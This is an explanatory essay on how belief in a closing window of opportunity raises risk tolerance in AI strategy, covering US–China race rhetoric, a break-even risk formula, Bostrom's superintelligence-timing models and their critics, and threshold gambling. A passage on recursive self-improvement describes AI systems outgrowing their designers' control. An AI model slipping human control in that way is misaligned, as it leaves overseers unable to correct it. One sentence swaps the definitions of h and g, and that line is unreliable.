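# How belief that a window of opportunity is closing shapes risk tolerance in AI strategy

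## What a closing-window argument claims

People who make a closing-window argument believe that an opportunity will soon be gone, so they advise accepting risks that people would normally refuse. Generals and house buyers have reasoned this way. The argument is now common in AI strategy, the debate over how fast companies and governments should build powerful artificial intelligence, who should build it, and under what rules.

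In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and President Donald Trump both started from the premise that the United States is ahead of China in AI and could lose its lead. Amodei wanted companies to use the lead as time for safety work, while Trump wanted to keep all of it. On 12 September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work could catch up. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical commentary on the essay, Amodei held that democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead. The next day, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down, Trump answered that the United States was leading and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

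### Windows and deadlines

A closing window is a period in which someone can reach a goal, and after which reaching it becomes impossible or much harder. The deadline is the moment the window closes. Both terms mean little until the speaker says who is pursuing the goal and what it is.

Windows differ in ways that affect how much risk they could justify. The launch window for a flight to Mars is unusually simple, and windows in AI strategy rarely resemble it. The planets line up for a fuel-efficient journey about every 26 months, engineers know the dates years ahead, nobody can change them, and a team that misses one launch can try for the next.

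The deadline is usually uncertain. When Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, checked that claim in January, experts put the American lead in models at a few months, alongside a commanding lead in chips. The size of a lead doesn't show when it will end, since it could hold steady or disappear quickly. Someone who knows the deadline can prepare until the last safe day and then act, but someone who doesn't know it runs some chance, with every month of preparation, of finding the window shut.

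Some windows close on their own, as when a president's term ends. Others close because a rival is catching up, and the pace then depends partly on what the first party does. The United States can slow China's progress by withholding chips, and it may speed it up by racing so openly that China races too. Both sides can also face closing windows at the same time. Bauschard points out that China could see an overwhelming American lead, which the United States would regard as safety, as a reason to act before that lead becomes permanent.

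People also disagree about whether a chance will come back. In the summer of 2026, the Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* described a "unique moment of opportunity" for negotiating a slowdown with China, with President Xi Jinping due in the United States that September. Beijing then rejected the idea of slowing down. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Singer attributed the refusal to current geopolitics and said Beijing's position could change once Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. On that reading, negotiators who failed in September might get another try. People who agree on a deadline can therefore still disagree about how much to risk to meet it.

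### Four quantities

Suppose a couple want to buy a house, and another buyer is interested in it. They could sign today, or they could first hire a surveyor to look for rot and subsidence, which would take weeks. Whether they should sign today depends on four quantities, and anyone who makes a closing-window argument asserts or assumes a value for each.

| Quantity | Meaning | For the couple |
| --- | --- | --- |
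| Risk of acting now (r) | The probability that acting at once ends in catastrophe | The chance that the house has a fault bad enough to ruin them |
| Closing rate (h) | The probability per year that the window closes, given that it is still open | The chance that the other buyer takes the house, counted here per week |
| Rate of safety gain (g) | The proportion by which a year of waiting lowers the risk of acting | The share of the risk that a week of surveying removes |
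| Loss from missing the window (L) | The share of the value at stake that the actor loses if the window closes unused, counting the chance that it reopens | How much of what they hoped for goes with the house, allowing for the chance of finding another like it |

At a closing rate of 20% a year, a window has about a one-in-three chance of still being open after five years. The yearly rates cannot be added together to give a 100% chance of closing, because each applies only if the window is still open when that year begins.

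The rate of safety gain is a proportion, so its value depends on how much risk there was to begin with. If the couple face a 10% chance of ruin, a week that halves it lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. If the chance is 0.1%, the same week with the same surveyor lowers it by only 0.05 points, and the other buyer is just as likely to get the house first. Waiting reduces the risk only if the couple hire a surveyor who can find the fault.

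L depends heavily on the alternatives. The couple lose little if the house is one of forty near-identical ones on an estate, but a great deal if it is the only one they can afford near a parent who needs care.

Higher h and L are reasons to act early, and higher g is a reason to wait if r is large enough for the reduction to matter. Together, h, g and L determine the break-even risk, the level of r below which acting now is better than waiting.

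Public arguments seldom give all four. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Taken literally, that puts L close to 100% and leaves out r and g. Superville and Tang also quote Trump as saying that critics were raising "things that won't happen", which bears on r. Amodei accepted that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous and rested the case for slowing mainly on g. He argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. His argument also implies that g can change over time. He thinks extra time would not have greatly reduced the risk in 2023, when others first proposed a pause, because the models of that time were too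 weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones.

Lifland (2026) takes a third position in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the research group AI Futures Project. Lifland agrees with Amodei that slowing down would reduce the risk, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. From this estimate, Lifland concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

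### What urgency can change

Risk tolerance is the greatest probability of catastrophe that an actor will accept in pursuit of a goal. It is a property of the actor, and it may be higher or lower than the actor's situation warrants. People who say that a deadline "raises risk tolerance" can mean several things, which the example of the house buyers helps to distinguish.

The couple might work through their four quantities, find that a 3% chance of a ruinous fault is worth taking because they will never see such a house again, and sign. Here urgency has changed how much risk it is reasonable to accept. Alternatively, they might have lost five houses to faster bidders and be so sick of losing that they would now sign at 15%, although nothing about this house justifies it. Urgency has then changed their willingness to take risks. Or they might keep their 3% limit but skip the survey because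 there is no time, glance at the walls and estimate the chance of a fault at about 1% when it is really 10%. In that case urgency has made them assess the risk less carefully, and they exceed their own limit without knowing it.

An outside observer cannot tell these couples apart, because they all sign early. The same problem arises when an AI company cuts its safety testing from eight weeks to two because a competitor is about to release a model. Its managers may have weighed the tradeoff correctly, they may have become reckless, or they may no longer be learning how dangerous their model is. If asked, they would probably give the first explanation in every case, and they might believe it.

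Each possibility calls for different evidence. Arithmetic can show how much risk a deadline justifies for given values of the four quantities. Experiments and case histories are needed to find out whether people under time pressure stay within that amount, and whether they still measure the risk properly.

### The AI terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and frontier companies are the few that build them. Amodei uses "pacing the frontier" to mean that companies take enough time to make each new model safe and let outsiders confirm that they have. Companies could still train new models, whereas a pause would stop development for a while. Martin's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, traces the preference for pacing to fatalism in the industry. In this view, someone will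 build the technology sooner or later, so an indefinite pause is not practical, but slowing development somewhat might be.

Computing power, or "compute", is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes it as access to advanced AI chips, though those chips also need data centres and electricity. Compute matters in this debate because governments can count chips and restrict their sale, which is much harder to do with ideas. The size of a country's lead also depends on whether it is measured in research or in compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead over China at a few months in research and development but several years in compute, where the ratio is about nine to one. Someone who worries about the research lead will therefore see a much shorter window than someone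 who relies on the compute lead.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work about as well as people can, though writers differ on how capable it must be. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best human experts in almost every field. In a January 2025 newspaper article, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) described AI between these two levels. They expected that by 2027 there would be systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields of science and engineering, able to complete tasks that would take people months or years. They compared this to "a country of geniuses contained in a data center".

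The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Martin explains that this alarms people because once models are more capable than the humans who design and train them, those humans can no longer impose their will on them. If that is right, it could be impossible to undo a mistake made at this stage, or to make up for a missed chance to prevent one. This is why people in AI strategy often describe their window as the last.

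### Who uses the argument

One version of the argument is about money. Investment in AI is enormous (Martin cites a projection that AI capital spending could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027), but booms end. People who need that money, whether to build a data centre or fund a safety institute, can therefore argue that they should act while it lasts, with less thorough checks than they would otherwise want.

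Another version concerns the national lead. In a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. A stronger version is that governments should reject safety measures that would slow them down. Speed and caution can conflict even within one person's thinking. In an earlier essay, as Semafor summarised it, Amodei wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

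The last main version of the argument comes from people who work on AI safety. Some believe they are in or near "crunch time", the short period before transformative AI (AI that changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution did) in which most of the influence over the outcome lies. If they are right, a year of work now may count for more than a decade of work later, and they have a reason to sacrifice savings, health and reputation that they would normally protect.

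Campaigners for a pause or a treaty also argue that a window is closing. Before US–China talks planned for September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote that nobody should expect the talks to produce a treaty but that it would be "far more foolish not to test that opening". Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. These writers think it is urgent to slow AI development, not to build AI faster. For them, the risk of acting now is that a rival uses the pause to pull ahead.

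An actor can respond to a closing window without committing to anything irreversible. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government create "option value" for international cooperation by using its talks with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. Option value is the benefit of keeping an irreversible decision open while learning more. This preparation has to start early, but its purpose is to keep a later agreement possible, and so to make the window close more slowly.

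## How much risk a deadline can justify

If a group deploys a powerful AI system today, it runs some probability r of catastrophe. If it waits, safety work lowers r, but the group may lose the chance to decide in the meantime. The break-even risk depends on how much safer a short delay would make the decision and how likely the delay is to lose that chance altogether.

### The basic formula

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists several earlier attempts to work out this tradeoff. The simplest is a model Binder published in 2021, in which humanity faces a constant yearly chance of extinction from causes such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. A superintelligence that shares human aims would permanently remove that danger, and one that does not would kill everyone. The only goal is to reach the safe outcome. The window therefore stays open for as long as humanity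 survives, and the closing rate h is the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than superintelligence.

Waiting lowers the deployment risk at a rate of g × r a year, since g is the proportion by which r falls. It also brings a yearly chance h that humanity dies out first, and that would throw away a deployment with a 1 − r chance of going well. So waiting is worthwhile as long as

g × r > h × (1 − r)

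The best moment to deploy comes when the two sides are equal. At that point the chance of success is growing each year by exactly the proportion h. Solving for r gives the break-even risk:

r = h / (h + g)

Above this level the group should wait, and below it they should act. If safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, the break-even risk is about 1% when h is 0.1% a year, 9% when h is 1%, 50% when h is 10%, and 75% when h is 30%. (The formula treats both rates as continuous. Working in whole years gives slightly higher figures, such as 81% for the last one.)

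Even a background hazard of one in a thousand a year justifies a 1% chance of killing everyone, because a hazard that never stops would eventually kill everyone anyway.

The justified risk depends on the ratio of h, the rate at which safety work reduces the danger, to g, the rate at which the window closes. A window that closes at 10% a year justifies a 17% risk if safety work halves the danger each year, and a 91% risk if safety work reduces it by only 1% a year. In this model, pessimism about safety research is a reason to hurry, because waiting reduces the danger so little.

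The acceptable risk also depends on whose window is closing. Humanity as a whole might face a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, while a government that fears nuclear attack might put its own chance of destruction at 1%. With g at 10%, the government would accept a 9% deployment risk when humanity should accept only 1%. Binder concluded that publishing a safety technique can therefore make the world more dangerous. If the technique cuts the deployment risk from 15% to 5%, the government gains a reason to deploy, although humanity would still do better to wait.

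### When missing the window costs only part of the value

Missing the window in Binder's model means extinction, so L is 100%. Few missed windows lead to a total loss. A company that misses a funding round may raise less money later, and a country that loses its technological lead still exists.

The model needs only a small change to cover these cases. Count success as 1 and catastrophe as 0. A group that misses the window keeps 1 − L. If S is the chance that the window is still open at time t, then planning to act at time t is worth

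S(1 − r) + (1 − S)(1 − L)

The first term covers the case where the window is still open and the group acts. The second covers the case where it has already closed. As t increases, S falls at the rate h and r falls at the rate g. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = hL / (h + g)

This is the earlier formula multiplied by L. With risk falling by 10% a year, the break-even risk works out as follows.

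| Closing rate (h) | L = 100% | L = 50% | L = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% a year | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1% a year | 9% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| 10% a year | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 30% a year | 75% | 37.5% | 15% |

Greater urgency can raise the break-even risk towards L, but never above it. If the window will shut in the next minute, the group can either act, which is worth 1 − r, or let the chance go, which is worth 1 − L. It should act only if r is smaller than L.

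Suppose the risk of acting now is 30% and falls by 10% a year, the window closes at a rate of 30% a year, and missing it would lose 20% of the value. The break-even risk is 15%, and the risk takes about seven years to fall that far. The window has only a one-in-eight chance of lasting that long, so waiting will probably mean missing it. Waiting is still the right choice, because acting now preserves 70% of the value in expectation, never acting preserves 80%, and waiting until the risk reaches 15% preserves about 81%.

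The risk a deadline can justify therefore depends heavily on L. Taken literally, Bessent's warning about a Chinese victory implies an L of 100%, the first column of the table. Some people also put L at 100% because they treat anything short of a particular result as complete failure. The other columns apply to someone who expects a Chinese lead to be harmful but survivable.

The scale assumes that a catastrophe is exactly as bad as losing everything. Anyone who thinks a failed deployment could be worse than extinction should use a lower break-even risk. If it would be twice as bad as losing everything, the break-even risk halves.

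### Known dates and unknown ones

So far we have assumed that the window could close at any moment. If the group knows the closing date, and delay does no other harm, it should wait until the last day while the risk falls, then act only if the remaining risk is below L.

Not knowing when a window will close can by itself justify taking much more risk. Consider two windows that each last five years on average. In both, acting now carries a 30% risk, which falls by a tenth each year, and missing the window would lose half the value. If the window closes exactly five years from today, the group should wait the full five years, when the risk will be about 18%. If it closes at random, at a rate of 20% a year, acting is better than waiting whenever the risk is below 33%, so the group should act now, at 30%.

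An election date or the end of a treaty therefore justifies less haste than its nearness might suggest. It does justify early preparation, because the group must be able to act on the last day. Many real windows fall between these two cases. A lead over a rival might be nearly certain to last another year and doubtful after that. In that case h is low now and will rise, and so will the break-even risk. The group can spend that year preparing.

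### What waiting can teach

Waiting can also show people how large the risk is. The formula leaves this out, and it can reverse the answer.

Suppose a company thinks its new system has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. That figure is an average over two possibilities: an 80% chance that the system is fairly safe, with a 2% risk, and a 20% chance that it has a serious flaw, with a 42% risk. Missing the window would lose 20% of the value. No safety work is under way, so g is zero and the formula gives a break-even risk of 20%. The company should launch immediately, for an expected value of 0.90.

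Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal which kind of system it is, and the window has a 10% chance of closing during that year. The company launches if the test finds no flaw and gives up the opportunity if it finds one. This plan is worth 0.93, even though testing doesn't make the system safer. It remains the better plan until the chance of the window closing that year reaches about 31%.

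The gain from 0.90 to 0.93 is option value, which exists because launching is irreversible and the test could change whether the company launches. Waiting is also irreversible if the window closes for good, so whether it is worthwhile depends on h. The company might also learn about the window itself, for instance that its competitor is further behind than it feared.

When the company expects new evidence, it should set a rule for which findings would make it launch, keep working or stop, instead of choosing a launch date in advance.

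### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom uses this kind of arithmetic to ask when people should launch superintelligence, and his conclusions alarmed many readers. He compares developing AI to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the Russian roulette that critics often invoke. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will kill them a little later. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

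The paper takes what philosophers call a person-affecting perspective, which here means that it counts only the interests of people who are alive now. Its first model offers a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a failed launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy as long as

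(1 − r) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the assumed gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 people could otherwise expect, the limit would be 33%.

In the terms used above, 97% is L. Someone who never sees a launch gets 40 years out of a possible 1,400, and so loses 97% of them. The highest risk that a now-or-never choice can justify is always L.

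Bostrom's second model lets people wait for AI to become safer. Each person's window closes when they die, which happens at a rate of 2.5% a year if people have 40 years left. The formula for the best launch date in the paper's appendix then gives a break-even risk of hL/(h + g). Here h is the death rate, g is the rate at which risk falls, and L is the 97% break-even risk that made the paper notorious, which applies only if waiting is impossible. If ordinary safety progress reduces risk by 10% a year, the break-even risk drops to about 19%.

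The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress, including these.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
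| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch, as the column for a 50% starting risk shows. At 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk so little that more people would die during the delay than it would save. At 90% a year, the safety work is nearly finished in under two years, so there is no need to wait longer. Delays are longest at intermediate rates, where progress is fast enough to justify waiting but too slow to finish the work soon.

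### Impatience, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then supposes that people care 3% less about each successive year. The best delay gets longer, because most of the benefit of a launch lies centuries away and counts for little. With a 50% starting risk and 1% yearly safety progress, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. In effect, discounting cuts L from 97% to about 44%.

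If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life today, L rises again to about 72%, because impatient people want that better life soon. With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, the best delay is 9.4 years in the basic model, 11.3 years with discounting, and 6.7 years with both discounting and the better life.

Making the prize still larger raises the acceptable risk surprisingly little. Bostrom points out that even an infinitely good future would justify only a limited risk at launch, about 34% with 3% discounting and 10% yearly progress. A larger prize makes it worse to die before the launch, but also worse to ruin the launch by hurrying. Describing an even more wonderful future therefore soon stops strengthening the case for speed.

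Many people are also more cautious about their lives than an average of life-years implies. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. When Bostrom adds a degree of risk aversion taken from health economics research, the best delay in the last example grows from 6.7 years to 8.4. Even with this caution, the risk at launch is still roughly 20% if risk falls by 10% a year, and about 4% if it falls by 50% a year. In this model, the final danger depends far more on the speed of safety work than on people's caution.

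### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models above assume that safety work proceeds at a constant pace. Bostrom thinks it will speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with the work. In a more elaborate model, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months after AGI arrives, then at 25% a year for another year. After that, the easy problems run out and progress becomes slow.

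These assumptions usually favour a short pause between building AGI and deploying it widely. If AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is nine months if today's risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. It reaches five years only if today's risk is 95%. A pause of 1.3 years recurs in the results because that is when the fast progress ends.

Bostrom next assumes that people can also speed up progress towards AGI. With a starting risk of 50% in the same scenario, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

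The advice depends on the assumed burst of safety progress. Bostrom chose the rates of 70% and 25% to illustrate the idea. There is some reason to expect such a burst, and Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little rests on similar reasoning. But people who follow the advice speed up first, and they benefit later only if they actually pause. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months, so a developer that paused for more than a year would lose its lead unless its competitors paused too.

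How fast the window closes could also change. If near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous, for example by spreading biological weapons, more people would die during a long pause. Medical progress would have the opposite effect. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years. People could then wait perhaps 50 years for a very safe launch, and most of them would live to see it. Research on ageing that doesn't depend on superintelligence could therefore help keep this particular window open.

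People's windows also close at different rates. Someone who is 85 or gravely ill has less time to wait than a healthy 20-year-old, so they have reason to accept a higher risk. People whose lives are hard have less to lose, and Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. So no single launch date can suit everyone, even if they all agree on the probabilities.

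### Adding tests

Bostrom's last model includes safety tests. The system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. These crude tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

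Even crude tests improve the outcome in all eight scenarios that Bostrom examines, though only by 0.06% to 3.6%. Testing can lead to more caution or less. In one scenario, the average wait before launch rises from 1.3 years to 3.2 and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%. In another, the wait falls from 6.3 years to 4.2 and the risk rises from 15% to 17%, because good results let people launch sooner. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

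### What Bostrom's critics object to

The most important objection is that the paper leaves out future generations. If only people alive today matter, the window closes at 2.5% a year, the rate at which they die. If what matters is that humanity survives and flourishes, only the destruction of civilisation closes the window, because the descendants of people who die can still launch. If we assume a background risk of such destruction of 0.1% a year and keep g at 10%, the break-even risk falls from 19% to 1%.

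Bostrom knows this argument and cites his own 2003 paper on how even very long delays can be best from this wider viewpoint. He says that he would not endorse the person-affecting perspective all things considered, and that he studied it as one part of a more complicated ethical view.

Even slight concern for future generations also changes the result substantially. One reader of the paper proposed assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of nine, which would reduce the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

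Other critics doubt that the paper is right even about what living people want. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people want things that a count of healthy life-years leaves out, such as their children's happiness and the world's survival. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that concern for one's children favours a later launch, but concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because someone can care much less about future people than about present ones and still think it would be terrible if there were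 none.

The mathematician Häggström makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!*. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also accuses Bostrom of giving readers the message that AI development should go faster, while leaving himself able to tell critics that he was only working out what one ethical view implies. The accusation has some merit, because the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), names the person-affecting stance only after stating the surgery comparison as fact.

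Häggström's other main objection is about consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but nobody has asked humanity, and Häggström notes that Bostrom's paper never raises the matter. Bostrom replied in the comments that patients also need to understand the tradeoffs before they decide, and that his analysis can inform the choice whoever makes it. His reply defends doing the analysis but doesn't justify acting on it without consent.

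It is hard to say what asking people for consent would involve. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, accepts that medical consent does not transfer neatly to projects that affect everyone, because no large project could go ahead if each person had a veto. He proposes democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. For the launch of superintelligence, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This would take time, so anyone who accepts the requirement needs to keep the window open long enough to meet it.

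Häggström also warns against applying the same risk limit repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström points out that a company which accepted that risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and so would its competitors. After about 35 releases, the cumulative risk of extinction would exceed 50%. Closing-window arguments make this mistake easy, because each release can seem to have its own deadline. A break-even risk calculated for the whole transition to superintelligence has to cover all the steps combined.

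Bostrom concludes that the paper's analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His models assume that someone can choose the launch date, but in reality nobody controls it and many people want different things. Trying to reach the ideal date could make matters worse, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. He also advises readers of the forum version not to focus too much on the specific numbers.

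## When falling short makes a gamble rational

A deadline can also justify risk in a way that the break-even formula leaves out. Some people face a need threshold, a minimum result they must reach by a deadline, with anything less counting as failure. A tenant who owes $1,000 on Friday and will have only $900 may face eviction just as surely as one who has nothing. The tenant might sensibly stake the $900 on a bet with poor odds, because keeping it leads to eviction anyway.

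This reasoning does not depend on the closing rate. The tenant knows the date exactly. In the earlier calculations a known date was a reason for patience, but here waiting would fail because the date comes before the tenant could earn the other $100 next week.

### Bold play

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the theory in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. Shepp (2009) describes its premise, which is that the mafia will kill a debtor in a casino unless the debtor repays in full. The debtor therefore cares only about the chance of reaching the sum owed.

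Say the debtor has $100 and owes $200. On an American roulette wheel, a bet on red wins 18 times in 38 and pays even money. The debtor could put the whole $100 on red, which succeeds 47% of the time, or could bet $10 at a time until the money either reaches $200 or runs out. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article that takes its title from the book, derives a formula for the small bets. For someone trying to double a starting sum of n equal stakes, it reduces to

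chance of success = 1 / (1 + (q/p)ⁿ)

where p is the chance of winning each bet and q the chance of losing it. With ten stakes of $10, the debtor succeeds only 26% of the time. In a game that slightly favours the player, the order reverses.

| Chance of winning each bet | One bet of $100 | Repeated $10 bets | Repeated $1 bets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18/38 (roulette) | 47% | 26% | 0.003% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |

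Roulette players lose about 5 cents on average for every dollar they bet. A bold gambler trying to double $100 bets it all at once. A cautious one betting $10 at a time makes about 92 bets on average before doubling the money or losing it all, so the 5% loss applies to about $920 instead of $100. Luck tends to even out over many small bets, so they help a gambler who has favorable odds but hurt one who needs luck to reach the goal.

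Bold play means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. A debtor with $150 would stake $50 and, if it lost that bet, stake the remaining $100, which succeeds 72% of the time. Siegrist proves that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are even or worse, though others can equal it. When the odds are favourable and the casino sets a minimum bet, betting the minimum each time is best.

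A deadline affects the two games differently. At roulette the debtor should play boldly regardless of the deadline, and *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2016) extends that result to gamblers with limited playing time. In the favourable game, betting $10 at a time takes about 95 bets on average. If the casino will close after the next spin, the debtor has to stake the full $100, and the chance of success drops from 69% to 52%. The big bet is then the right choice only because there is no time for the better plan, so this debtor should try to get the deadline moved before placing it.

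### A small bird before a cold night

For a small bird in winter, the target is enough energy to survive until morning, and the deadline is dusk, when it has to stop feeding. In 1981 the biologist David Stephens worked out that the bird should choose whichever food source gives it the lowest chance of missing that target. *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002) illustrates this with a bird that can have three seeds for certain or take an even chance of six seeds or none. It should take the three seeds if they are enough to survive the night. If they are too few, it should gamble, because the certain option means death and the gamble offers a 50% chance of survival. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule.

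The rule also covers options with different averages. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the calculation, which assumes that the energy gained follows a bell curve:

z = (need − mean) / standard deviation

A lower z means a better chance of meeting the need. Suppose a safe option yields 9 units on average with a standard deviation of 1, and a risky one yields 8 with a standard deviation of 4.

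| Need | Safe option succeeds | Risky option succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 84% | 50% |
| 10 | 16% | 31% |
| 20 | practically never | 0.1% |

A bird that needs 10 units should take the risky option, although it yields less on average. The two options are equally good when the need is about 9.3. When the need is 9.2, the safe option is still better, although it succeeds only 42% of the time, compared with 38% for the risky one. So someone whose careful plan will probably fail still needs to check that the gamble would do better.

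The last row applies to people who think their position is nearly hopeless. Lim and colleagues point out that variance makes little difference to survival when the need is far out of reach. With a need of 20, the gamble raises the chance of meeting the need by so little that almost any side effect would be a reason to refuse it.

Whether a gamble is rational also depends on how much time is left. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, state Stephens's condition as a forecast: the bird should gamble if its present reserves, plus what it can expect to gain before dusk, fall short of what it needs. A hungry bird at noon may have plenty of time to feed safely, so Houston and Rosenström reject the common inference that low reserves are enough to justify risk. They also note that a bird following the rule would never abandon the risky option because of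 a loss, since losing leaves it even further behind. For the same reason, someone who gambles to reach a threshold and loses should expect to want to gamble again.

The rule is a piece of reasoning about what would be best, and experiments on animals have given it only patchy support.

### Pulling the goalie

In ice hockey, a team losing near the end of a game can replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, used a season of results from North America's National Hockey League to work out when it should. With the goalkeeper off, a team's chance of scoring in any ten seconds rises from 0.65% to 1.97%, but its opponent's rises from 0.65% to 4.30%. On average, the team therefore concedes more goals than it scores. That hardly matters to a team already losing, because a two-goal defeat earns the same points as a one-goal defeat.

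Asness and Brown worked backwards from the last ten seconds of a game, comparing pulling the goalkeeper with keeping him in at each step. They found that a team should pull its goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left if it is one goal down, and with 13 minutes left if it is two down. (An earlier draft gave 5:40 for one goal because of a data error.) Coaches have usually waited until about the last minute. By then, at the paper's scoring rates, a team one goal down has roughly a 4% chance of equalising in ordinary play and about a 10% chance with six attackers.

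The team shouldn't gamble as soon as it falls behind, because with enough time left it has a fair chance of equalising through ordinary play. The rarer the kind of success it needs, the earlier it should gamble. If teams scored half as often, a team one goal down should gamble with more than 12 minutes left, and if they scored twice as often, with about three minutes left.

Coaches can also undo this gamble by putting the goalkeeper back on if the team equalises. Zaman and Tan, in *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*, examined how the speed of that change affects the best time to pull the goalkeeper, for a team one goal down that restarts play near the opponent's goal. The best time is about 9 minutes from the end if the coach needs a minute to get the goalkeeper back on, and 15 minutes if it takes only 20 seconds. Decisions to deploy a powerful AI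 system may be much harder to reverse, which weakens any comparison with hockey.

Asness and Brown think coaches wait too long to pull the goalkeeper, partly to protect their reputations. A coach who pulls the goalkeeper early and loses 5–0 looks reckless, while one who waits until the last minute, as most do, and loses 2–1 looks unlucky. So even under a deadline, some people who face a real threshold take less risk than they should.

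### Cliffs and rock bottoms

Poverty creates thresholds too. *The desperation threshold*, a doctoral thesis (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026), describes a "cliff", where a small loss means that people can no longer meet a basic need, and below it a "rock bottom", where further losses make little difference. Rent creates a cliff because a tenant who pays 90% of it can still lose the home. Rock bottom might be destitution, or it might be set by a welfare system or the option of defaulting on a debt, which limit how much a person can lose.

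People who have barely enough to meet their needs should be unusually careful, and people who fall short should take gambles they would otherwise refuse. Suppose someone is €600 short of what they need and can choose between a certain €500 and a 50% chance of €800. The gamble is worth only €400 on average, but it is the only option that could cover the shortfall. If the same person were €400 short, they should take the €500, which covers the gap. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026), in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, argue that this could explain why some studies find that poor people avoid risk and others that they seek it. Their own survey evidence is mixed.

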